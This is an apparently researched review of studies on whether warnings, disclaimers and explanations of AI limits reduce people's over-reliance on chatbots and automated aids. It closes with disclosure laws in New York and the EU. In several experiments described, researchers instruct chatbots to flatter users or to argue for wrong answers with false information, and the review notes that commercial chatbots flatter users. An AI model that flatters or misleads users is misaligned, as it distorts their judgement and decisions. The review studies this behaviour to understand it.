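In all three successes, people could do the task reasonably well without the aid, which seems close to a requirement. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may default to a model's output when a task demands more than they can process, and a notice doesn't make the task easier. But having an alternative isn't enough, since the drone users who had only the indicator could also have inspected the photographs.

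Specific information helps mainly by showing people which cases deserve the extra effort. People learned from debugging that the AI and its highlighting could be wrong, but not which reviews to doubt. The written message in the drone experiment named no weakness, yet people knew which choice it referred to because it appeared right after they had made it. Good timing can apparently substitute in part for a precise description. Where software can't time the message, as with a printed manual, users need a description they can match to what is in front of them, such as "reviews under 50 words" rather than "cases where the model's accuracy is low".

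These comparisons involve different tasks and people, and several features change from one row to the next, so they can't establish how much each feature matters. Blanchard and colleagues likewise judge targeted cues promising but supported by little evidence, and find the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings. They add that none of the studies they reviewed compared a risky kind of content with a safer one in the same design.

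None of the experiments in the table compared stating a weak spot alone with stating it and explaining its cause. Cabrera's woodpecker result shows that people can correct an AI without knowing why it errs, at least when software points to the error. Knowing the cause might matter more when users have to find the risky cases themselves, including ones that no notice lists.

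## Can saying why a system fails increase reliance on it?

The main evidence against the view that explaining why a system fails always makes people more careful comes from three studies in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). Students at Cameron University looked at slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also classified each slide.

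According to the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the aid made either half as many errors as people typically made or twice as many. Some participants also learned that it might go wrong because the shading from a tree can look like a human figure.

Participants initially assumed that the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even the better aid, unless they knew why it might err. Those who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted". The abstract reports the direction of the effect but not its size.

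An example with invented numbers shows why the same explanation can help with one aid and do harm with another. Suppose a person working alone makes 20 errors in 200 slides, the better aid makes 10, and the worse aid makes 40. The person follows the aid on a random 30% of the slides, and hearing why it fails raises that to 50%.

| | Errors when following the aid on 30% of slides | Errors when following it on 50% |
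|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 17 | 15 |
| Worse aid | 26 | 30 |

The sentence about trees is true of both aids and gives no information about how often either one fails. If people rely on an aid more after reading it, whether they are right to do so therefore depends on luck.

Dzindolet and colleagues compared people who were given a reason for the aid's mistakes with people who weren't. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reason from the effect of admitting that the aid makes mistakes, which may make its maker seem more trustworthy even without an explanation. To separate them, the researchers would have needed a group that read only that the aid sometimes reports a soldier where there is none.

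### Explaining an error and explaining a boundary

In Itoh's three-group micro-world experiment of the same year, people who knew the reasons for a limit tended to expect less of the automation. The two results need not conflict, because the reasons explained different things. Tree shading explains occasional errors on the ordinary slides that the aid normally handles, while Itoh's participants learned why the automation stopped being dependable past a certain point. Understanding that boundary shows people where to stop relying on the system. Tree shading gives them no obvious place to stop, since a slide of open country may well have trees in it.

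People's earlier experience with the system probably mattered too. The students at Cameron had seen the aid fail and trusted it less as a result. In the micro-world, experience sometimes raised expectations instead. In both cases, being told why the system fails seems to have weakened the effect of that experience. For instance, a student who knows about the trees can dismiss an error as a trick of the light.

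If this account is right, giving a reason will lower reliance among people who have seen a system succeed past its limit and raise reliance among people who have seen it fail within its limits. Neither experiment tested this prediction, which would require giving both kinds of reason for the same system. The micro-world result concerns what people expected, while the measures in the soldier task included whether people relied on the aid.

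Driver-assistance limits are mostly boundaries. In Matsuo and colleagues' simulator, drivers who heard the reasons for those limits crashed less often than the others. Explanations of why chatbots fail are usually more like the tree-shading explanation. "The model predicts likely words, so it sometimes invents facts" correctly explains errors that can appear in almost any answer. A user who has just caught a chatbot inventing a reference might become more forgiving after reading this, without getting better at spotting the next invented one.

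### When the system explains its answer

Much of the research that people cite on explanations and over-reliance is about explanations of individual answers, such as a chatbot's reasons for saying that Paris has hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo, and not about explanations of limits. Such reasons give the user grounds for accepting an answer, whether or not it is correct, while an explanation of a limit gives grounds for doubt.

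In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such explanations on 308 people in the United States. Participants answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, they saw one response from Theta, a fictional language model that got half the answers wrong. The researchers also varied whether the response included a supporting explanation and whether it included links to three sources.

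| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% |

The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers. People agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own.

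Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5. They therefore increased over-reliance, but people's overall accuracy also rose slightly. If Theta had been right 80% of the time instead of half the time, the same rates of agreement would have given 66% correct answers with explanations and 58% without. So an explanation that increases over-reliance can still be worth giving when a system is usually right and its errors do little harm.

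Sources were the only addition that raised agreement with right answers and clearly lowered agreement with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When a wrong answer came with links, most people who opened one still got the question wrong, but 37% got it right, compared with 24% of those who didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so part of that gap may reflect differences between the two groups.

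Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, it answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83% of those that had consistent ones. Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, which occurred in three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers, so those three questions may have been easier. The 70% agreement is more striking than the difference, because the evidence against each answer was a few lines below it.

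Many people evidently don't read an explanation closely enough to find its faults. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment that tried to make people pay closer attention. Zana Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 people online and put obstacles in the way of a quick answer, such as a checklist or a timer. When the simulated AI gave wrong suggestions, people who met these obstacles did better than people who received explanations. They also disliked the obstacles, which is a problem for a product that people can stop using.

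The results suggest that people can take the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality, and a carefully written account of a system's limits might give the same impression. But Theta's users read nothing about where it tended to fail, so the results don't show that explaining a limit would have the same effect as explaining an answer.

### Teaching people how AI fails

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru tested a lesson that covered AI's limits, the reasons for them and what to do about them. All 36 students in the analysis were in their last year at Estonian high schools, and all read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. Nineteen of them, chosen at random, read for about three and a half minutes more. They learned that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, that it can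 fail at simple logic and invent facts, and that they should check its answers. They also saw screenshots of real mistakes.

The students then tackled eight mathematical puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 49% |
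| Good decisions | 63% | 57% |

The lesson reduced the students' use of correct advice far more than their use of wrong advice. Only the fall for correct advice is statistically significant. With so few students, the estimate for wrong advice is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of 13.

One likely reason for the failure is that the stated limit applied to every puzzle. All of them required mathematical or logical reasoning, which the lesson listed as a weakness, and ChatGPT was right on half of them. The warning was accurate, but it could not help anyone tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The lesson also described ChatGPT's errors as unpredictable.

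The students also had little knowledge of their own to use in place of the advice. They rejected wrong advice 69 times, but then picked the correct answer from four options only 22 times (32%), compared with 25% for guessing. In the experiments with decision aids, too, specific warnings helped mainly when people could do the task reasonably well by themselves.

The procedure may have exaggerated the harm. Students had to accept or reject ChatGPT's answer before giving their own, and a rejected answer disappeared from the options. A student who clicked "no" just to work through the puzzle unaided counted as under-relying.

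Puppart and Aru cite two experiments with better results. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin (2021) found that a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data. The warning might have worked because it told people when to expect worse performance.

A longer lesson with practice also did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school. Two days before the test, 76 of them attended a two-hour workshop on how language models generate text and why they make mistakes, where they also practised judging answers and improving their questions. In the test, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested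 question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete question | 67% | 52% |
| Followed up after accepting one | 28% | 59% |
| Accepted a complete question | 79% | 74% |
| Average mark (of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The pupils became more careful mainly where care was needed, since the groups did not differ reliably on the complete questions. They also got better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. But the gain in marks was small, and the groups may have differed from the start because the school's timetable determined which classes attended. The design can't show whether the pupils benefited from learning why chatbots fail or from practising what to do about it. Practice seems more likely to have helped, because it taught them an alternative to accepting the first answer.

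A randomised trial in Sydney measured people's willingness to ask ChatGPT health questions, a decision that comes before any answer. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues analysed results from 592 Australian adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT. Participants saw a short animation about asking it health questions, a set of images or neither, then rated how likely they were to ask it about various health problems. For higher-risk problems, the average rating out of five was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. Ratings for lower-risk problems did not change.

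A good notice should produce this kind of selective caution, and the trial found it in a much larger sample than Puppart and Aru's. But participants only reported how they would act, and they did so shortly after learning what they should do. Someone worried about chest pain at two in the morning may act differently. The trial also does not show how people would treat a wrong answer once they had asked.

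### Trained people who still went wrong

NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. This group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the physicians who received suggestions without errors.

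The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training reduced the harm from ChatGPT's errors. Suppose the errors lowered the trained physicians' scores by 10 points. The training prevented most of the harm if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, but none of it if they would also have lost 10. The trial shows only that training did not fully protect physicians from the errors. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from good suggestions helping one instead of bad suggestions hurting the other.

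One trial did include the missing comparison, between AI users who were taught about the tool and those who weren't. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at the Boston Consulting Group a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 70% of those with GPT-4 alone solved it, compared with about 60% of those who also received an overview of how to use it well. That difference measures the effect of teaching. People usually quote the drop from the roughly 84% who solved it without AI, which measures the effect of having the tool.

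The consultants who had learned more about the tool did worse on a task beyond its ability. The trial split 758 consultants across two kinds of task and three groups, or about 126 per combination if evenly split. A ten-point gap between groups of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The overview also concentrated on getting good results from GPT-4, so the finding is better evidence about teaching people to use a tool than about telling them why it fails.

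### Do reasons create an illusion of understanding?

Researchers can test the worry that reasons give users a false sense of mastery, or an illusion of understanding. To attribute over-reliance to this illusion, they have to show that an explanation made people more confident in themselves without improving their judgments, and that this confidence led them to rely more on the system. The studies differ in how much of this they show.

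| | What people learned | Evidence of an illusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Why an answer is supposedly right | Yes, about single answers |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Why an aid makes mistakes | Possibly |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | How to use GPT-4 well | Possibly, if the gap is real |
| Puppart and Aru | How ChatGPT works and fails | No; the lesson just didn't help |
| The physicians' trial | 20 hours of AI literacy | No; it can't show the effect of teaching |

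Kim and colleagues come closest to a full demonstration. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised people's average confidence in their own answer from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, while the share who answered correctly fell from 22% to 17%. The share who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. People felt they had learned enough when they still needed to ask more. But this false sense of understanding was about topics such as the lungs or the population of Brazil, and the experiment did not test what people believed about how Theta worked.

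The soldier task fits the idea less well than it might seem. Students who learned that tree shading causes errors had learned something true. If they then excused the aid's errors too easily, they misjudged how often it would fail. To show an illusion of understanding, the researchers would have had to ask students how well they understood the aid and then test whether they did.

Puppart and Aru asked students how well they understood ChatGPT. Those who had read the lesson agreed more strongly that they knew how it worked (3.4 on a four-point scale, against 2.8) and how to use it wisely (also 3.4 against 2.8). Their decisions were no better, which is one sign of an illusion of understanding. However, they were no more confident in their answers than the other students, and they followed ChatGPT less often. They did not feel significantly better informed about its limitations, which the screenshots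 of mistakes were meant to teach, but they may have known about those already.

Reliance was also lower after the debugging exercise in the study by He and colleagues, whereas an illusion of understanding would have raised it. Participants in both experiments saw failures, through screenshots or corrections, and these vivid examples may have influenced them more than any feeling that they understood the system.

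Some evidence links knowledge of AI to overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which nearly everyone who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and people who knew more about AI overestimated by more. But those people had their knowledge before the study and may already have been more confident. In the French school, pupils' ratings of their familiarity with ChatGPT and its reliability were almost uncorrelated with their marks (a correlation of 0.01), so how well informed users feel is a poor guide to how well they will use a system.

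## Do "can make mistakes" notices change what chatbot users do?

The notice that most chatbot users see is far shorter than a lesson on how language models work: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." This general warning and instruction can only remind users that the system is fallible.

Most people already know that generative AI can make mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. People who used AI were about as aware of its mistakes as people who didn't.

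Respondents also marked phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. "Verify the results" received about four helpful marks for every unhelpful one, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". Kelley and colleagues, three of whom work for Google, recommend that companies replace vague, repeated warnings with practical advice on checking. But people may dislike a notice that works, as they disliked the helpful obstacles in Buçinca's experiment.

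### Medical students and ChatGPT's second opinion

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's standard notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses. A message attributed to ChatGPT then argued for the other diagnosis, and the student could switch. Some randomly chosen students saw the notice displayed prominently with the message.

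Students switched in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (1 means no difference), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 2.59. Starting from 15.3%, that interval corresponds to switching rates of roughly 8% to 32%. The notice could therefore have halved advice-taking or doubled it, so the paper's title is more definite than its data justify.

The interval is wide partly because the students so rarely took ChatGPT's advice. Kıyak and colleagues found that the students gave it about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research, and suggest that their trust in ChatGPT was already too low to fall much further. A reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes might have more effect on people who trust it, such as the participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz.

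A bigger limitation is that the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so whether students switched does not show whether they were right. The trial therefore measures advice-taking more than over-reliance, and even a large fall in switching would not have shown that the notice improved anyone's judgement.

The notice may have made some students think harder about their diagnosis without changing it. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who did not see it, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

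### A disclaimer that did change answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used questions with right answers so they could measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. The 400 participants, recruited online, answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could answer again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

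One group of 100 saw a disclaimer at the end of every piece of advice. It reminded them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, because the chatbot might not have the full context. Another group saw red or pink highlighting on the words for which the model's uncertainty was highest. A third saw an argument that implied an answer without stating it.

The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

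| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and implied answers reduced over-reliance the most, but people who saw them also followed less of the good advice. With the disclaimer, people followed less bad advice (borderline statistical significance, p = 0.05) and slightly more good advice, though that increase could easily be due to chance.

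Bo and colleagues divided the share of right advice that people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 on the logic questions (p = 0.04). This was the only significant result among twelve comparisons, which covered three interventions, each tested once on the logic questions and at three thresholds on the estimates. If no intervention had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still be significant nearly half the time. The result also rests on just two questions, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

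The jars gave a less encouraging result. Here the researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 400, sees advice of 600 and settles on 500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If any weight above 0.5 counts as reliance, the disclaimer lowered reliance on good advice from 80% to 74% and on bad advice from 61% to 53%. Neither change was significant. People seem to have become slightly warier of all the advice, without getting much better at telling good from bad.

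The tasks may differ because users can check the chatbot's answer in one but not the other. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a person who takes the reminder seriously can reread the passage and test the chatbot's argument. Someone looking at a photograph of a jar of beans can't check the chatbot's estimate by counting, because some of the beans are hidden.

The disclaimer also contained more than the standard ChatGPT notice. It told people what to do and gave part of a reason, that the chatbot didn't fully know the context. No group saw the instruction without the reason, so the experiment can't show whether the reason had any effect.

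### Warnings in the classroom

Two studies with students also found that notices changed behaviour. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, 2024) tested several notices on students using a chatbot as a tutor. Bo and colleagues report in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that a disclaimer in that tutoring study reduced students' over-reliance on incorrect guidance.

The classroom trial also tried showing students the system prompt, the developer's background instructions to the chatbot. Students' confidence in their answers seemed to become better calibrated, and they pasted the exact assignment question into the chat less often. A system prompt describes how the tutor works but doesn't explain why a language model makes mistakes. Students said they would prefer information about the tutor's performance.

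Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, ran an experiment with 252 school students. Warning some of them that the on-screen character in their mathematics software might make mistakes led them to seek help more often. Whether they relied on the software less depends on where they sought that help. In tutoring software, seeking help often means asking the program for a hint. If that was the case here, the warning may have made students use a fallible system more.

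### Doubting, checking and relying

Several steps must follow a warning before it can prevent a mistake. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). They also distinguish trying to check an answer from succeeding, since a person can look for an error and miss it. A general warning mainly affects skepticism, and the later steps are up to the user.

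All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and found nothing wrong. In one study the review describes, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. People who relied on it heavily tended to copy whole paragraphs, and they sometimes accepted false information after hesitating over it. Their hesitation suggests they already had doubts, so a notice designed only to create doubt would have done little for them.

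In the experiment with the logic questions, the disclaimer reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but people who saw it did not rate the chatbot's advice as significantly less accurate. Blanchard and colleagues interpret the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but the results for the disclaimer suggest almost the opposite.

In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, three quarters of the 890 people who gave a usable answer said they check AI output at least sometimes, and a quarter mentioned comparing it with other sources. People probably check less than they report. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never opened a link even when the sources were one click away.

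The survey answers also suggest why a warning may not lead to checking. Some people said that checking takes the time they were using AI to save, and a clearer warning wouldn't change that. Others trusted AI for a mistaken reason, for example because "it has access to the entire internet". The warning "can make mistakes" doesn't correct this misunderstanding. Giving the reason, that a chatbot can produce a false statement without having found it anywhere, might correct it, but the survey didn't test this.

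About one respondent in nine checked answers that looked suspicious, seemed absurd or contradicted what they already knew. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and three of the wrong ones look odd. A person who checks only those three will conclude that the chatbot is right 97% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. Because they count the seven plausible mistakes as correct answers, they become less likely to check later ones.

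### Warning people that a chatbot flatters them

Some chatbots tend to agree with users and approve of what they have done, even when the users are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people about this fault protects them from it. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own life, such as having excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

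One group saw no banner above the chat. A second read only that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth read the same warning and that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the differences from the group without a banner, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.18 is small. It means that if you picked one person from each group at random, the person who had seen the banner would report less trust about 55% of the time.

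| | AI only | Flattery | Flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

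The two banners about flattery significantly lowered all three measures of how people saw the chatbot. None of the changes in the bottom two rows was significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a flattering chatbot but not how much it influences them, and that warnings may therefore give a false sense of protection.

However, the strongest banner reduced people's belief that they were right almost as much as it reduced their trust in the chatbot's performance (0.09 versus 0.11). The interval for the effect on belief runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, so an effect as large as those on trust remains possible. The evidence on making amends is stronger, because the interval for that banner excludes any improvement of 0.15 or more, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting.

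Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the trial also can't show how much the flattery influenced them. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict than other chatbots did. If that effect was small in this trial, a banner might have halved it without producing a detectable difference.

The banners did not change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings, which a factual warning doesn't change. They cite an experiment by Chan and Sengupta (2010) in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that a warning may make people rely on the system more by giving them a false sense that they understand it. But in one of the two papers they cite for this, by Puppart and Aru, students followed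 ChatGPT less often after their lesson.

No banner gave a reason for the flattery. Commercial chatbots may flatter users partly because developers train them on people's ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A user who knew this might give the chatbot's approval less weight. The trial doesn't show whether adding this explanation would work better than the warning alone.

### Adding a reason to the warning

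*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that difference, though with an article instead of a live chat. In two experiments with about 1,200 people, most participants read a misleading article that the researchers produced with ChatGPT. The article argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Participants then rated their agreement with statements on the subject and their trust in AI-generated information in general.

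In the first experiment, one group saw ChatGPT's standard notice after the article. Another group read a 174-word passage before the article. The passage explained that AI systems learn from biased human data and can't distinguish accurate from inaccurate information when they generate text. The second experiment used a longer passage with more examples, including invented experts and statistics. It also tested a correction that described the article as misleading and summarised criticisms of the theory.

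| | Trust in AI information | Agreement with the article's position |
|---|---|---|
| Standard notice | No significant change | No significant change |
| Short explanation | Lower | No significant change |
| Longer explanation | Lower | No significant change (p = 0.07) |
| Correction | No significant change | Lower |
| Longer explanation and correction | Lower | Lowest |

People who read both the longer explanation and the correction did not agree with the article's position significantly more than people who had never read the article. The combination worked better than either part alone. Perhaps the explanation gave people a general reason for doubt, and the correction showed them what to doubt. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who read only the explanation became more sceptical of AI but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws.

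The explanation on its own may still have had a small effect. In the second experiment, it reduced agreement by an estimated quarter of a standard deviation, compared with 0.36 for the correction, and the two effects did not differ significantly. With about 100 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed an effect as small as the explanation's.

These experiments don't isolate the benefit of giving a reason, because the explanation was about 25 times as long as the standard notice and came before the article instead of after it. It also didn't explain the particular errors in the article, which was misleading because the researchers had asked ChatGPT for one-sided or false arguments. Agreement with an economic theory is an imprecise measure of over-reliance, since some people would have supported the theory anyway.

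Kıyak, Bo, Ibrahim and their colleagues did not compare the same warning with and without a stated cause either, so the question Itoh, Inahashi and Tanaka asked about a simulated plant has no direct answer for chatbots. The nearest evidence suggests that an explanation lowers people's trust in AI more readily than it changes what they conclude from a particular text.

### Notices and feedback

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, students who had seen an aid miss alarms checked it more than students who had only been warned. Chatbot users often lack that experience because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what people learn from a chatbot's mistakes when nobody points them out.

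Undergraduates first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it argued against whatever answer the student had given. The researchers gave some students the correct answer after each conversation and gave the others no feedback.

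The table shows how many students the chatbot persuaded in the last conversation. The first two rows come from separate experiments in which the student felt unsure about the last question. The other two rows come from an experiment in which the student had answered the last question correctly with about 95% confidence, so the chatbot's advice was always wrong.

| Last question | Feedback | Chatbot had been right | Chatbot had been wrong |
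|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student right and confident | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student right and confident | No | 38% | 48% |

When students got no feedback, four wrong answers in a row from the chatbot made no significant difference to whether they followed its fifth. The instructions in the first two experiments had warned everyone that "The advisor may not always be correct" and told them to think critically. No group went without this warning, so its effect is unknown, but it was evidently not enough to help students recognise a chatbot that had been wrong every time.

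On a seven-point scale for how often the chatbot had been wrong, students who received no feedback gave the consistently wrong chatbot an average of 4.0 and the consistently right one 3.0. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students may have been dimly aware of the problem without acting on it. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, they had some skepticism, but it did not change their reliance.

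Feedback helped students judge how accurate the chatbot had been, but not whether its current answer was right. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer after four correct ones, 67% of the students with feedback gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those without feedback. Feedback on a good record can therefore increase over-reliance on the next mistake, which resembles the ripple effect. This matters for products that are usually right, because users who check their answers will mostly find them correct.

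These conversations were unusually persuasive because the chatbot was told to win the argument and allowed to give false information. A commercial chatbot is also unlikely to be wrong five times in a row. Still, people often ask chatbots about things they can't judge for themselves, and may learn the right answer months later or never. In such cases, a company whose notice has failed to reduce over-reliance can't count on experience to reduce it.

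### Do users stop noticing the notice?

Habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they encounter it, is a popular explanation for why chatbot notices fail, but the evidence for it is thin. The trials described above lasted for a few questions or a single conversation, which is too short to show a warning losing its effect. Bo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their disclaimer might stop working in long-term use, much as hospital staff learn to ignore monitors that sound too many false alarms.

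*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports evidence of "banner blindness" from a survey of 52 people. Participants read short paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in various positions or none, and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. For the paragraphs about AI, the average rating was 3.11 out of 5 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. Across the whole survey, the position of the disclaimer had no significant effect.

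The second figure raises a more basic problem, because people who had seen no disclaimer reported that it had influenced them moderately. The ratings therefore can't reliably measure influence. Each person also read only about ten paragraphs in one sitting, so the results provide little evidence about someone who has seen the same disclaimer under a chat window for two years.

A notice may be ineffective because users have learned to ignore it, or because they already knew that AI makes mistakes, as the high awareness in the survey by Kelley and colleagues suggests. A new design or less frequent display could restore the notice's effect if users have stopped seeing it. But if they see it and already agree with it, a company would have to give them different information, such as which kinds of answer are most often wrong.

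Habituation to a notice also differs from growing trust in a chatbot. One respondent in that survey described checking answers at first, then becoming more trusting after using AI for a long time. That person might have stopped checking even if there had been no notice. Changing the wording every month would address habituation, but would do little about trust built up over hundreds of answers that seemed fine.

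### Does a disclaimer make a chatbot seem honest?

Admitting that its product makes mistakes may make a company seem more trustworthy, so a disclaimer could increase reliance. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox. The evidence is a few open-ended answers, including one from a person who felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. These answers show that some people react this way, but not that the reaction is common.

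The larger trials give no sign that disclaimers raise trust on average. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, banners that disclosed the chatbot's flattery lowered trust in its morals, which should have risen if the banners had made the chatbot seem honest. Spearing and colleagues found that ChatGPT's standard notice did not significantly change trust in AI information. Averages could still hide a minority who find a disclaimer reassuring while others become warier. To find out, researchers would need to identify the people whose trust rises and check whether they then accept more wrong answers.

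Dzindolet and colleagues' participants relied more on the soldier-spotting aid after learning why it might err, which could also be because the explanation made it seem honest. The chatbot trials make this a little less likely, because admitting to mistakes did not raise users' trust in those trials. But Dzindolet's students had already seen the aid fail, and people may respond differently to an admission of error when they have just seen the system make one.

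## What do disclosure laws require, and does the evidence support them?

In 2026 the New York legislature almost unanimously passed a bill requiring generative AI systems to display a notice that their outputs "may be inaccurate". Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

Other laws require more detail, or something other than a warning. They differ in which of the five kinds of content they cover (that errors happen, how often, where, why, and what harm follows) and in whether the information goes to a consumer or to an organisation that can train its staff. None of the laws below requires a maker to explain why its system has a limit.

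### Europe: instructions for organisations

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 13 of the Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The instructions must give the system's level of accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it, and those that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. To take an invented example, the instructions for a system that ranks job applicants might state that it agrees with experienced recruiters on 88% of applications, that the figure falls to 70% for people with a gap in their employment, and that parents returning to work may lose out as a result. Users would then know how often the system fails, where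 it fails more often and what harm could follow, but not why it fails.

Two clauses come close to requiring a reason for a system's limitations. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Such information might show why the system ranked one applicant low, but not why it performs badly on a whole group. "When appropriate", the instructions must also give specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the data used for training and testing. A deployer who learned that the training data included few people with employment gaps could guess the cause of the weakness. But the provider doesn't have to state that cause, and the qualifying phrases may allow it to omit both kinds of information.

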